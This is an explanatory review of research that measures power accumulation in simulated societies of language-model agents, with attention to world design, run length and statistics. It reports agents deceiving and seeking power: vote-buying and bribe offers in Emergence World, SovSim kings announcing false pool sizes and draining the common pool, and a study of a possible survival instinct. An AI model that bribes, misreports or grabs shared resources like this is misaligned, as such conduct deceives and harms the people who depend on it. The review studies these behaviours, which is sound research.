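# Measuring power accumulation in simulated societies of language-model agents

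## Simulated societies of language-model agents and what power means in them

A simulated society of language-model agents is a computer program in which many AI agents live, trade or govern together in one artificial world. Each agent is a language model that repeatedly reads a description of its situation, chooses an action and receives the result. The world may be a town with shops and a council, a betting market, or a common resource that all the agents draw on. Researchers set the starting conditions, run the simulation and read the logs. Those who study power examine whether money, votes or control over decisions becomes concentrated among a few agents, and why.

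### One agent, one turn

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) describe such a loop in unusual detail in *Generative Agents*. They built Smallville, a village in the style of the video game The Sims, with 25 agents. One agent, John Lin, runs the pharmacy.

John starts with a one-paragraph description in English, which says that he likes helping customers, lives with his wife Mei and his son Eddy, a music student, and knows some neighbours better than others. This description is a persona prompt, which is text that tells an agent who it is, what it values or what role it plays. The software splits John's prompt at the semicolons and stores each piece as one of his first memories.

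At every time step, a server determines what is within John's visual range and adds it to the memory as a plain sentence. For example, at 4:56 on a February afternoon, it adds that Eddy is taking a short walk.

By now the memory holds far more than fits into one request to the model, so the software gives every memory three scores to decide which to include. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for each game hour since the software last retrieved the memory. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the language model assigned when the memory was stored (tidying a room got a 2, asking a crush on a date an 8). Relevance is the similarity in meaning between the memory and the current situation. The software rescales each score to lie between 0 and 1, adds the three with equal weight, and includes the highest-scoring memories until the space is full. For John, this retrieves the memories that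 Eddy is his son, has a composition to finish, and likes to walk while thinking about music.

The software then combines a summary of John's character, the time, the observation and the retrieved memories into one prompt, adds a question about whether and how John should react, and sends it to the model. The model's output is that John could ask Eddy about the composition. The software rewrites John's plans from that minute on and generates the conversation line by line, using each speaker's memories in turn.

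Actions also change the world. When Isabella, who works at the café, makes an espresso, the software prompts the model for the coffee machine's new state and updates it to "brewing coffee". Agents within range receive the new state as an observation at the next step, and the loop repeats.

The base model is the trained language model that answers these calls, which in Smallville is gpt-3.5-turbo. The scaffold is the software around it that handles memory, scoring, planning, turn order and message routing. John may behave differently if the base model, the scaffold or the persona prompt changes, and we can't tell from the log of a single run which of them was responsible for what he did.

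*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a more recent platform, keeps these parts separate. It ran five towns of ten agents for 15 days, with the same roles, rules and starting resources in each. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture. The persona prompt assigns a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator, but does not restrict what the agent can do. The scaffold supplies three kinds of memory and more than 120 tools, and it also determines what an agent may do. For example, agents can vote only at the town hall, and a proposal needs 70% approval. An agent cannot get around either condition by writing something.

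That last point matters a good deal for anyone studying power. A persona prompt can tell an agent that it is the mayor, but only the scaffold can give it a mayor's rights. (Other agents may still believe the title and defer to it, which is power of a different kind.)

### Where the method comes from

The method descends from agent-based models, in which every agent follows a few fixed rules. In Sugarscape, the model at the centre of Epstein and Axtell's *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996), agents roam a landscape of sugar. Each agent goes to the richest spot it can see and eats the sugar there. Moving burns sugar at the agent's own metabolic rate, and an agent that runs out dies. Smallville replaced the fixed rules with a language model. Simulations have grown quickly since then, and *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) cites platforms from 2024 and 2025 with thousands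 to millions of agents. The old models remain useful as a check on the new ones. *SocioVerse2* (2026) implements Sugarscape twice, once with the classical rule and once with a chain of prompts, using the same types of observation and action in both.

### Three senses of power

A powerful person may be rich, persuasive or able to stop things, and is often all three. Researchers who measure power from simulation logs have to count these separately. An agent's holdings are the resources it owns at a given time, such as credits, energy or goods. Its influence is how much it changes what other agents or the group decide. Its capacity is the range of outcomes it could bring about, whether or not it does.

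A hypothetical town has ten agents with 1,000 credits between them and a council that votes every evening. Ada owns the mill and 600 of the credits, and speaks at every meeting, but has never swayed a vote in Ada's favor. Ben has 15 credits and wrote 17 of the last 20 motions the council passed. Cora has 50 credits and seldom speaks. The software allows Cora to cancel any vote, but Cora has never done so.

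A researcher who tracks credits will conclude that Ada dominates the town, while one who traces motions to their source will name Ben. Both will overlook Cora, because an unused veto leaves no event in the log. The researcher can find it only by reading the rules of the world or by running the simulation again and making Cora use it. One kind of power can also lead to another. Ada could start paying for votes at any time, and if Ben has worked out which motions Cora would cancel and no longer writes them, Cora is shaping the council's decisions without doing anything.

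In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds. The village had two clans of six and six agents without kin. Each round, the agents proposed to one another how to divide the work, and then each chose its own share. Nobody could enforce anything. The researchers measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals. Agents that made more proposals tended to have more authority, with a regression coefficient of 0.82 when all agents had the same skills and 0.78 when the groups had complementary ones. The coefficients for an agent's accumulated payoff were 0.10 and 0.16, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

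The design makes this result slightly less striking. An agent that proposes nothing can have nothing adopted, so part of the link is built into the measure. The villagers also pooled their output every round and shared it out by preference, which left little chance for anyone to build a fortune and buy compliance with it. So an agent like Ben can rise without money, but we can't tell from this village whether an agent like Ada would have outbid him.

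Agents can have influence even when there is nothing to own. In a naming game, agents must agree on a label for something, and no label is better than another. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) studies these games in populations that mix stronger and weaker models, across seven model families. The stronger model's label took over, and models within a family ranked in the same order by influence as by strength. The proposed explanation is that a language model repeats whichever label is most common in its memory, and larger models do so more consistently.

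Capacity is easiest to see when the rules assign it. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a boss or king draws on a shared resource after seeing what the others took, and can exploit whatever remains. Researchers can also estimate capacity directly, for instance as empowerment, which measures how much information, in bits, an agent's actions can carry into the future state of its world.

### Accumulation, concentration and power-seeking

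Accumulation is growth over time in one agent's holdings, influence or capacity. Concentration is how unequally the agents share any of these at one moment. If everyone in the invented town doubles their credits, every agent has accumulated but concentration is unchanged. If a fire destroys everyone's savings except Ada's, concentration rises sharply even though Ada has gained no credits. Power-seeking is behaviour aimed at gaining or keeping power, whether or not it succeeds.

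Wealth can become concentrated without any agent seeking it. In *Wealth Inequality*, Runestone Academy's textbook replication of Sugarscape, the distribution settles after about 200 steps, with a median holding of about 20 units of sugar and a maximum of more than 150. Epstein said in MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Societies* (1997) that the skew appeared in run after run, under many variations of the rules. The agents differ in eyesight and metabolism, but their basic rule includes no goal of getting ahead of others.

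Wealth can concentrate even when agents don't differ in ability. Suppose two agents repeatedly bet on a fair coin, and the stake is always a fifth of what the poorer one owns. If the poorer agent starts with 100 credits and wins, it has 120. If it then loses a fifth of that, which is 24, it has 96. Losing first and then winning also leaves it with 96. Although each bet is fair, one win and one loss leave the poorer agent with 4% less than it started with. In a large population that trades this way for long enough, nearly all the wealth ends up with one agent.

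*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) found that both skill and luck can concentrate wealth among agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. In each of 40 rounds, the agents bet into a common pool, and those who backed the right outcome divided it in proportion to their stakes. In one version, three agents read the same hidden bit through separate sensors, which were wrong 0%, 10% and 25% of the time. The agent with the error-free sensor finished with at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs.

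In the other version, two of the agents were clones with identical information. Qian had predicted that they would finish equal, but in two of the four runs that produced a usable score, they did not. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the clones occasionally bet differently. Because the agents tended to stake everything they had, a clone that bet on the wrong side in one such round was ruined for the rest of the run.

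The clones shared a base model and a signal, so a difference in goals cannot explain the difference in their final wealth. A researcher who inferred ambition from final wealth would have attributed it to the clone that got lucky. Betting to win may still count as power-seeking under a literal reading of the definition, because it is behaviour aimed at holdings.

Agents can also seek power without gaining it. In the Grok town of Emergence World, which was extinct within four days, agents made roughly 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Akkil and colleagues checked such offers against the records of credits, votes and proposals, and confirmed only two vote purchases and no bribes across all five towns. One purchase was a swap of votes with no money involved, and the other was a payment that the recipient publicly disowned and returned. Counting only outcomes would miss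 almost all of these attempts, while counting only offers would exaggerate how often votes were bought.

### Two uses of a simulation

Some researchers run these societies to model human society, while others run them to test the AI agents themselves. The two kinds of study can look identical, but they need different evidence.

A model of human society has to match the variation among people as well as the average person. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 studies. Most compared their agents with real data, but fewer than half explicitly assessed how much the agents varied, and most of those that did found less variation than among people. The paper describes the typical agent as an "average persona". In a game where players pick a number, for example, GPT-4 reproduced the popular human choices of 33, 50 and 66 but chose other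 numbers far less often than people do. This is a serious defect in a study of power, because concentration depends heavily on the extremes. A simulated town without a few very grasping and very passive residents may distribute power quite differently from a real one.

Agents can also err in the opposite direction. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) compares simulated older adults with real ones on their willingness to adopt something new. Trust, social networks and norms raised willingness in both groups, and trust had the largest effect. But the agents reacted more strongly than the people did, and were more willing in good conditions and less willing in bad ones. Agents like these can support a claim about the direction of an effect but not about its size.

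Believable behaviour may still be wrong. Park and colleagues had 100 people rank interview answers by how believable they were, and the Smallville agents' answers ranked above those of crowdworkers writing in character. Epstein (1999) pointed out in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* that even a simulation that reproduces the real pattern exactly provides only a candidate explanation. His example is a formula that draws a very good fern, but starts with the tip, then adds a few outer leaves and a piece of root, which is not how ferns grow.

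A test of AI agents does not require them to behave like people. Isabella, the café worker in Smallville, rarely turned down a suggestion for her Valentine's party, including a Shakespeare reading, and over time she took on the interests of whoever made the suggestions. Park and colleagues suspect the cause is instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. This behavior is an error in a model of a village, but it is a relevant result in a test of AI agents because an agent that rarely refuses is easy to lead.

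*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues for this second use, on the grounds that societies of AI agents deserve study in their own right. It argues that a full society needs individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population in sustained contact, and that no existing system has all of these. Smallville falls short because its agents shared cooperative goals and were too few.

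A test of AI agents needs evidence that the behaviour comes from the models and will reappear elsewhere, not that people would act the same way. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a world much like Sugarscape. Moving used 2 units of energy, standing still used 1 and reproducing used 150, and an agent died when its energy reached zero. The prompts did not include survival as a goal. It remains open whether these models would behave the same way in a different scaffold with real work to do, and whether their successors would.

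Some studies fall between the two uses. Ji and colleagues built their village to test a theory of Chinese rural society by the sociologist Fei Xiaotong, but checked the results mainly against the theory and used little data from real villages. Their finding that authority went to the agents who made the proposals is therefore fair evidence about agents running on DeepSeek-V3 in that scaffold, but weak evidence about villagers.

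## Choosing the world, the time horizon and the number of runs

The design of a simulated society partly determines the result. Agents can't build up wealth if no goods last overnight, and a two-week run can't show a takeover that would have happened in week three. For power to accumulate, a world needs a scarce resource, a way to store and transfer it, a return on what an agent already has, and rules that the agents can change.

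### What each feature does

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, varied scarcity directly. Five agents fish a shared lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish a round to survive. The fish they leave double each round, up to the lake's capacity. With a capacity of 100, the lake can yield 50 units every round, and the agents need only 35. In the harshest version, the capacity shrinks to 56, which yields only 28. When the agents had no power to make laws, 52.5% of the communities on the rich lake lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. None did on the poorest lake, mostly because it can't sustain five agents, so survival rates there would not show differences between models.

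Storage and transfer can change what agents fight about. Rehm also let agents pass laws, including laws that expel a member. On the poorest lake, only one of 40 communities avoided starvation, and agents often proposed expulsions. Rehm then added a common treasury of 100 units, which the agents could distribute by law. With the treasury, 11 of 40 communities avoided starvation, ten of them with all five members still present, and agents almost stopped proposing expulsions. Without the treasury condition, one could easily have concluded that scarcity alone turns agents against one another.

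Whether a relative lead grows depends on the returns agents earn on what they already hold. Suppose one agent has 100 credits and another has 200. Their Gini coefficient is 0.17. This index of inequality is 0 when all agents hold the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent holds everything. If both agents earn a flat 10 credits a round for 50 rounds, they end with 600 and 700, and the Gini falls to 0.04. If both earn 5% interest instead, the richer agent stays twice as rich and the Gini stays at 0.17. It rises only if the richer agent earns a higher rate. If the richer agent earns 6% and the poorer one 5%, the Gini reaches 0.26 after 50 rounds.

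*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) shows how much such a return can increase inequality. The experiment follows an earlier study of music charts, with 13 populations of language models and 48 songs. When the models chose independently, the Gini coefficient of the songs' market shares averaged 0.446. With a weak signal of what was already popular it averaged 0.706, and with a strong one 0.794. Inequality rose because the songs' past success influenced the models' choices, although the songs were no better. A designer can also make returns favour the poorer party. *Wealth Inequality in Agent-Based Economies* (2025) does this for each trade in a model much like the repeated coin bets described earlier, and this protection reduced inequality more than economic growth did.

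Letting agents change the rules gives them a reason to seek influence. If a council's decisions have no effect, a study may well find that agents don't compete to control it.

### Small resource games

Rehm's lake extends GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues built to test whether agents can share a resource without destroying it (*Cooperate or Collapse*, 2024). Each month, five agents privately decide how much to take from a pool of 100 units. The software then reveals what everyone took, and the agents talk. The remainder doubles, up to 100 units, but if the pool falls below 5, it never recovers. A run lasts at most 12 months.

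In GovSim, the fish an agent catches count only towards its score. The agent can't sell or lend them, or buy a bigger boat, so catching more one month gives it no advantage the next. The best model tested, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive in 53% of runs, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.06. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit to a group of four that had already had three months to settle down, survival fell to 33% and the Gini rose to about 0.28. GovSim can therefore measure the effects of greed, but not how agents use wealth to gain more wealth, so a low Gini there is no evidence that the same agents would share power in a world with investment.

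Small games have the great advantage that the researcher can work out the best possible outcome exactly and repeat the game cheaply. Rehm's additions of savings, a treasury and laws show that researchers can add features one at a time. Even with these additions, though, agents can use saved fish only to cover a later shortfall, not to catch more fish.

### Open-ended towns

*Project Sid* (2024), from the company Altera, placed agents in the video game Minecraft, where they gather materials and make things. Some possessions help an agent get others. For example, it needs an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. But in an open world the map can also produce inequality. In one test, 25 agents started too far apart to interact. After 30 minutes they had an average of 17 different items each, but some had fewer than five and the best had 30 to 40, mainly because of where they had started. A study of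 concentration in such a world has to equalise the starting places or shuffle them between runs to avoid measuring the effect of the terrain instead.

*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a town that has been open to the public since August 2025 and has tens of thousands of agents. Each agent has a human owner, who sets its long-term goals and can give it direct orders. The town is designed so that wealth helps an agent earn more. Better housing lets an agent make more advanced goods, enter higher occupations and apply for more jobs at once. The higher occupations also require education, which takes time and resources, and the score an agent needs depends on how other agents score. A job may be open only to the top 28% of agents by education score, which excludes about 72% of them even if everyone studies more.

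Median wealth in this town rose with education, and chief executives, school principals and hospital directors were among the richest. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the core rules produce these layers. The agents determined who ended up in which layer. Owners of agents that reached the top had often told them early on to study before working. This is only a correlation, and the researchers propose a randomised test.

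Other rules in the same town limit the power an agent can gain. A safety net gives food to agents that stay near collapse, so no agent can starve another into obedience. Goods trade through an automated pool, in which the stock of a good multiplied by the money in the pool stays constant. If an agent buys half the stock, the money must double, and the price (money divided by stock) quadruples. No agent can therefore empty the pool at any price, and because the pool is automated, nobody can refuse to sell to a rival. These rules are sensible for keeping a public economy running, but they remove two of the oldest ways of gaining power over others, so the town is much more useful for studying wealth than domination.

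### Conflict worlds

Some worlds let agents take things by force. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds one around Thomas Hobbes's theory that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign. Nine agents, all running on gpt-3.5-turbo, each started with 2 units of food and 10 of land. Every day an agent ate one unit of food and chose to farm, trade, donate or rob. The victim of a robbery could fight back, and the stronger agent was more likely to win (about 80% of the time if its strength score was 1.4 higher). The victim could instead concede, become the robber's subordinate and expect protection from other robbers. In each of the four baseline runs, all the agents eventually yielded to one ruler, which took 21 days in one run.

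It is easy to read too much into this 2024 result, because the prompt describes concession as permanent and the software does not let subordinates refuse a robbery by their superior. If no concession ever lapses, the number of independent agents can fall but never rise again. A natural control would be a run in which subordinates can leave.

Hunger doesn't explain the early violence either. A day's farming yields the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so 10 units of land produce an average of 5 units of food a day, and an agent needs only one. Yet robberies made up more than 60% of actions in the early days. According to the prompt, farming would not raise an agent's social position, successful robbery often would, and no ethical considerations applied. The four runs are decent evidence that gpt-3.5-turbo follows a detailed Hobbesian prompt, but much weaker evidence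 about what agents do when food is short.

*Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents* (Richards, Cowser and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a world with all four features, but it does not use language models. The researchers judged them poorly suited to numerical optimisation, so the 20 society members run on an algorithm called CAB, with settings that approximate human play. Each round, players decide how many tokens to keep, give to others or use to attack others. A wealthy player's tokens have more effect, so players who are already ahead gain more from both trade and conquest. Extra players act as institutions, which members can choose to join. These institutions collect fees, punish attacks and hand out money by fixed rules.

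The Gini coefficient in these societies rose from 0.59 to 0.72 over 80 rounds without institutions, and to 0.64 with a choice of two. The institution that aimed to reduce inequality attracted 39% of the members but held only 3.8% of the society's wealth. The other, which paid members back in proportion to their fees, attracted 35% of the members and held 13.9% of the wealth, because the rich preferred it. This second institution usually won when the two fought, so counting members would usually have predicted the wrong winner.

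A model like this is also useful as a baseline. If rule-following players produce the same concentration as language-model agents in the same world, the world is probably the cause.

| World | What is scarce | Storage and transfer | Return on holdings | Rules agents can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | A shared resource | Catch is a score, with no transfer | None | None that bind |
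| Rehm | Fish | Accounts and a treasury, moved by law | None | Laws written as code |
| *Project Sid* | Minecraft items | Inventories and shared chests | Tools open up rarer items | A tax law |
| Fan and colleagues | Goods, housing, top jobs | Money and goods, through a market | Housing and education open better jobs | None |
| Dai and colleagues | Food and land | Trade, gifts and robbery | Land yields food, and subordinates cannot refuse | Only who obeys whom |
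| Richards and colleagues | Tokens and wealth | Gifts and attacks | Richer players' tokens count for more | Which institution to join |

### Rules in the prompt and rules in the software

A researcher can state a rule in the prompt to measure whether agents obey it, or enforce it in the software to measure what they do within its limits.

In *Project Sid*, a constitution required 25 agents to deposit 20% of their inventories in a community chest, but they could choose whether to comply. They received a signal five times in ten minutes and had 20 seconds to pay each time. At first they paid about 20%. Three other agents campaigned for or against taxes, and another turned the population's feedback into amendments. The 25 agents voted on these, and the constitution changed halfway through the run. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the new rate was 5–10% and payments fell to 9%.

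In a control condition, the researchers ran the same campaign but froze the constitution, and payments did not change. So the campaigners seem to have changed payments by changing the law, not by persuading agents to cheat. An automatic deduction would have hidden this, because payments could not have changed under a frozen constitution, whatever the agents thought. But a voluntary tax is a poor way to learn how a 20% tax affects the distribution of wealth, since a different model might not pay it.

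Enforcing a rule is better than only stating it when the right it grants is under study, as with the king's turn order and extraction rights in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*. Many worlds enforce some rules and only state others. Akkil and colleagues enforced their voting rules but only stated the ban on theft, and they gave agents a working tool for stealing, so they could count thefts.

Laws that agents invent themselves are harder to enforce, because someone has to turn their sentences into changes in the world. Rehm points out that a translation layer loses or garbles any proposal it was not built to handle, so whoever writes that layer decides which institutions can exist. In Rehm's design, agents write each law as a short Python program. The software tests the law on a copy of the world, shows voters a preview and, if a majority approves, runs it every round from then on.

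The form of the ballot can then affect how agents vote. Rehm took one expulsion law from a run and put variants of it to eight models. Only 8.3% of votes were in favour when the preview named the agent who would be expelled, compared with 54.7% when the expulsion was delayed to a later round and the preview showed nobody leaving. Two-thirds of the voters in the delayed version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so most had not missed it. How often agents vote to remove a rival therefore depends partly on how the ballot presents the removal, and a study should report exactly what voters saw.

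### When to stop

A distribution may look stable because it has settled, or because the run ended before it could change. In an extreme case from GovSim, agents running on Llama-3-70B used up the resource in the first month of every run. Their Gini coefficient was about 0.09, not far from GPT-4o's, but it reflected only that five agents had caught similar amounts in a single month.

Conflicts can also start late. In one 80-round run by Richards and colleagues, two institutions grew peacefully side by side for the first 30 rounds. A follower of one attacked a follower of the other in round 35 and again in round 50, and by round 52 the institutions were attacking each other. Some of the researchers' other experiments lasted only 30 rounds, and a run of that length would have ended before the first of these attacks.

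When Dai and colleagues limited agents to one day of memory, the society took more than 90 days on average to unite under a ruler. When they made the model's choices more predictable, agents robbed and resisted more, and the society united later or not at all. The researchers concede that these societies may only have needed more time than the budget allowed, so a run that ends without a ruler doesn't show that one would never have emerged.

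In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) found that the wealth order barely changed over two simulated weeks, with a correlation of 0.964 between start and end. If every later two-week period disturbed the order as much, the correlation with the starting order would be only about 0.62 after 26 weeks (0.964 multiplied by itself 13 times). This is a rough extrapolation, but it shows that a two-week run can't rule out much larger changes over several months.

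The horizon should be several times longer than the slowest route to power in the world. In AIvilization, an agent has to earn money, study, improve its housing, win a better job and then recoup what all this cost. If the run stops before the last step, agents that invested in study will look poor. Extending a few runs well past the planned end also helps. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) extended runs of simulated opinions from 100 rounds to 5,000 for nine combinations of topic and starting opinions, and each settled into a narrow band.

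A flat Gini curve doesn't show that the same agents stay in power. If the richest and poorest agents swap places every week, the Gini stays the same, but no agent holds power for long. AIvilization analyzes wealth only at the end of the experiment, so its analysis doesn't show whether the chief executives keep their positions. Logging each agent's rank over time would show this.

### One society is one observation

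Agents in the same run read one another's messages, compete for the same goods and live under the same laws. Their outcomes therefore depend on one another, so 25 agents in one town are not 25 independent pieces of evidence about such towns. The unit of analysis for a question about concentration is the society, and each run supplies one value.

*Project Sid* draws error bars in two ways. Its charts of single tax runs have a 95% confidence interval across the 25 agents, which describes how much those agents differed from one another. Its comparisons between conditions have an interval across four simulations, and only that interval helps show whether another run would give the same result. By a standard formula, *k* runs of *m* agents each give as much information as *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent agents, where *r* is the correlation between agents in the same run. With four runs of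 25 agents and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 agents are equivalent to about 7.7 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to four, the number of runs.

Adding agents does not solve this, because one early accident can still determine which agent ends up in charge. Individual accidents do cancel out in population averages, such as the share of agents holding each opinion. When Guan and colleagues repeated a billion-agent opinion simulation five times, these shares varied by at most 0.006% of their averages. In a million-agent version with live calls to a language model, they varied by up to 0.34%.

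The number of runs needed depends on the comparison. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether letting agents charge interest raises concentration. For each of five random seeds, the researcher runs the town twice from the same starting state, once with interest and once without, and notes which run has the higher Gini. If interest makes no difference, either run is equally likely to have the higher Gini, so the chance that the run with interest is higher in all five pairs is (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32. A two-sided test also counts the chance that the run without interest is higher in all five, which gives 2/32, or p = 0.0625. This is the lowest p-value an exact two-sided sign test can produce with five pairs, so the result can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the differences are.

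Six unanimous pairs give a p-value of 2/64, or 0.031, but a single exception raises it above 0.05. Nine unanimous pairs give 2/512, or about 0.004, and nine with one exception give 0.039. Nine pairs, not counting ties, is a sensible minimum for a paired design because it is the smallest number that can include one exception and still fall below 0.05.

Rehm's study compared communities with and without the power to make laws in 40 pairs of runs on the rich lake. Survival was 75% with lawmaking and 52.5% without it. Both communities had the same outcome in 25 pairs. In the other 15, the lawmaking community did better in 12 and worse in three, which gives p = 0.035, or 0.211 after correction for the six such comparisons in the study. The improvement may well be real, but 40 pairs were not enough to establish it.

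Unanimous results from a handful of runs deserve similar caution. If only half of all runs in a world ended under a single ruler, all four runs in a set of four would still end that way about one time in 16. Dai and colleagues nevertheless take their four out of four as ruling out chance.

On a fixed budget, simulating more agents per run means doing fewer runs. *Project Sid* studied the spread of a religion in a single simulation of 500 agents. For roughly the same number of agent-hours, a researcher could run 20 separate simulations of a 25-agent town. The larger simulation lets researchers observe things that the small ones can't include, such as ideas travelling between towns, but they can't tell from one run whether the ideas would travel the same way again.

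## Giving one agent more rights than the others

A designer who wants to study unequal power can start with equal agents and observe whether power accumulates and who ends up with it. The designer can also give one agent more rights from the first round, to observe what it does with that power and how the others react.

Giving one agent more power from the start saves time, since a ruler may take months of simulated life to emerge, or may never appear. It also makes causes easier to identify. An agent that wins power in an open contest may rule harshly because it has power, or because harsh agents tend to win such contests. In the society that Dai and colleagues simulated, agents reached the top by robbing others until their victims yielded. If the designer assigns the role instead, the agent's character doesn't affect whether it gets the role, so comparing the results with those of a game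 among equals shows the role's effect. However, this method doesn't test whether the agent would have sought power itself.

Designers can also give agents unequal holdings. *Rich man and Lazarus* reports an experiment in which people paid into a shared fund from randomly allocated endowments. Mild inequality did not significantly change how much the group contributed. When one of the four players had more than the other three combined, the group contributed significantly less.

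### One right at a time

The boss and king mentioned earlier come from SovSim, the simulation in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*. Four agents share a pool of 120 dollars for up to 12 rounds. Each round, an agent takes a multiple of 3, normally up to 30. Whatever the four leave doubles, up to 120, but if they leave less than 12, the pool is permanently lost. An agent's payoff for the round is a third of what it took plus a quarter of what all four left.

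Suppose all four agents take 15. They leave 60, which doubles back to 120. Each earns 5 from its own catch and 15 from the remainder, which makes 20 a round and 240 over twelve rounds. (They could earn even more by taking nothing, which pays each of them 30 a round.)

Suppose one of the four agents is a king, who moves last and may take as much as he likes. The three peasants take 15 each and leave 75. If the king takes all 75, he earns 25 and the game ends. He gains 5 in this round but gives up 220 over the other eleven.

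SovSim has four games that give one agent progressively more rights. In the equal game, four citizens choose at the same time how much to take from the pool. In the second game, a boss moves after three workers and sees what each of them took, but may still take only 30. In the third, a king replaces the boss and has no such limit. In the last, the king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and the announcement can be false. Because the boss and the king in the third game differ only in the limit, comparing their societies shows the limit's effect.

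Each of eleven models played each game five times, for 55 runs per game. The table averages the results over the models. The leader's share is the fraction the leader took of what the others had left, averaged over rounds. Payoff equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so 1 means all four agents earned the same.

| Game | Runs lasting 12 rounds | Rounds survived | Total payoff | Leader's share | Payoff equality |
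|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal citizens | 52 of 55 | 11.7 | 894 | – | 0.996 |
| Boss | 36 of 55 | 9.5 | 712 | 32% | 0.95 |
| King | 15 of 55 | 5.0 | 340 | 57% | 0.85 |
| King who may misreport | 7 of 55 | 3.7 | 249 | 70% | 0.71 |

Compared with the equal game, the survival rate fell by an average of 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could misreport. Over the three unequal games together, survival time fell by 49.0% and total payoff by 52.3%.

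These averages combine kings that behaved very differently. The GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash kings sustained the pool in all five king runs, while the Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 27B kings took everything in round one of every run. Under a boss, who could take only 30, the Mistral and Gemma societies lasted all 12 rounds in every run. GPT-5's societies also lasted all 12 rounds in every boss run, but they averaged only 3.8 rounds under a king.

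The most lopsided result came from Grok 4.1 in the misreporting game. Its payoff equality was 0.25, the lowest possible with four agents. In all five runs, the peasants took nothing and the king took all 120.

Among the six models in the main analysis, kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually one that was too low. The prompt told the king that the figure did not need to match the true one, which weakens this as evidence that the models are inclined to deceive. For these six models, the power to misreport did not make the pool run out significantly sooner, but it did make payoffs significantly less equal and raise the king's share.

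Across the eleven models, the leader's share correlates at −0.86 with the number of rounds the pool survived. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because money the king takes can't grow back. The share can also be misleading because it is an average over rounds. Llama 3.3's king took 60 of the 75 dollars left in round one, or 80%, and nothing in round two, when the peasants had left only 3 dollars. His average share was 40%, only 10 points above that of GPT-4o's king, whose pool lasted all 12 rounds. Anyone using this measure should report the first round separately.

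### Greed or poor foresight

A king who empties the pool in round one looks power-hungry, but he also serves his own interests badly. Against peasants who always take 15, a selfish king who planned ahead would take 15 in each of the first eleven rounds and all 75 in the twelfth, for a total of 245.

GPT-4o's king took roughly 15 to 20 dollars a round from the pool until round 11, then about 75 in round 12, reasoning that sustainability no longer mattered in the final month. So a pool that survives for 12 rounds doesn't show that its king was generous, and a collapse in round one mainly suggests that the king didn't plan.

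GPT-4o-mini did not plan ahead when it played the king. In one run, with 78 dollars available, it compared the payoffs for that month only and took 72. Yet in a separate quiz, all six models in the main analysis, including GPT-4o-mini, chose the sustainable strategy over immediate gain in 92% to 96% of questions. GPT-4o-mini could evidently compare the two strategies when asked to, but did not do so as king.

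The prompts may have contributed to this. They contain the formula for "your payoff this month" and a request for this month's decision, but no goal for the game as a whole. They also describe the doubling and the cap, but not the rule that a pool below 12 dies. A king who left 6 dollars could reasonably have expected 12 the next month. Leaving 6 would have been a poor decision even without the unstated rule, but under that rule it killed the pool.

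Sometimes the peasants did most of the damage. Peasants running on o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 often reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so they might as well take the maximum. The o4-mini peasants took about 27 dollars each in round one, which left 39. Even a boss limited to 30 could have finished off that pool. Here, expecting the king to abuse his power was enough to ruin the commons, whatever he intended.

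A researcher could separate these explanations with some fairly cheap additions:

- **Scripted players.** Put a language-model king among peasants who are programmed to take 15 whatever happens, and language-model peasants under a king programmed to do the same. The first version isolates the king's choices and the second isolates the peasants' fear.
- **A forecast.** Show the king its expected total over all 12 rounds for each amount it could take. If it stops emptying the pool, the cause was poor foresight.
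- **A price on the right itself.** Before round one, offer the agent the choice between being a boss and paying a fee to be a king.

The fee is the most direct test of a wish for power, because we can calculate what the right is worth. Against the scripted peasants, a boss does best by taking 15 for eleven rounds and 30 in the last, for a total of 241.25. A king can reach 245, so unlimited taking is worth 3.75 dollars to a selfish agent that plans perfectly. If an agent has seen these totals and still pays 10, it is paying for something other than money. An agent that refuses to pay 2 has little interest in the right, even at a price below its value.

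### People as bosses and kings

SovSim adapts a laboratory experiment with students. In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) put 280 people into 70 anonymous groups of four and paid them according to their choices. The common-pool games had the same 120 dollars, payoff formula and rights for bosses and kings as SovSim. Of the groups in these games, nine played as equals, eight had a boss and 19 had a king.

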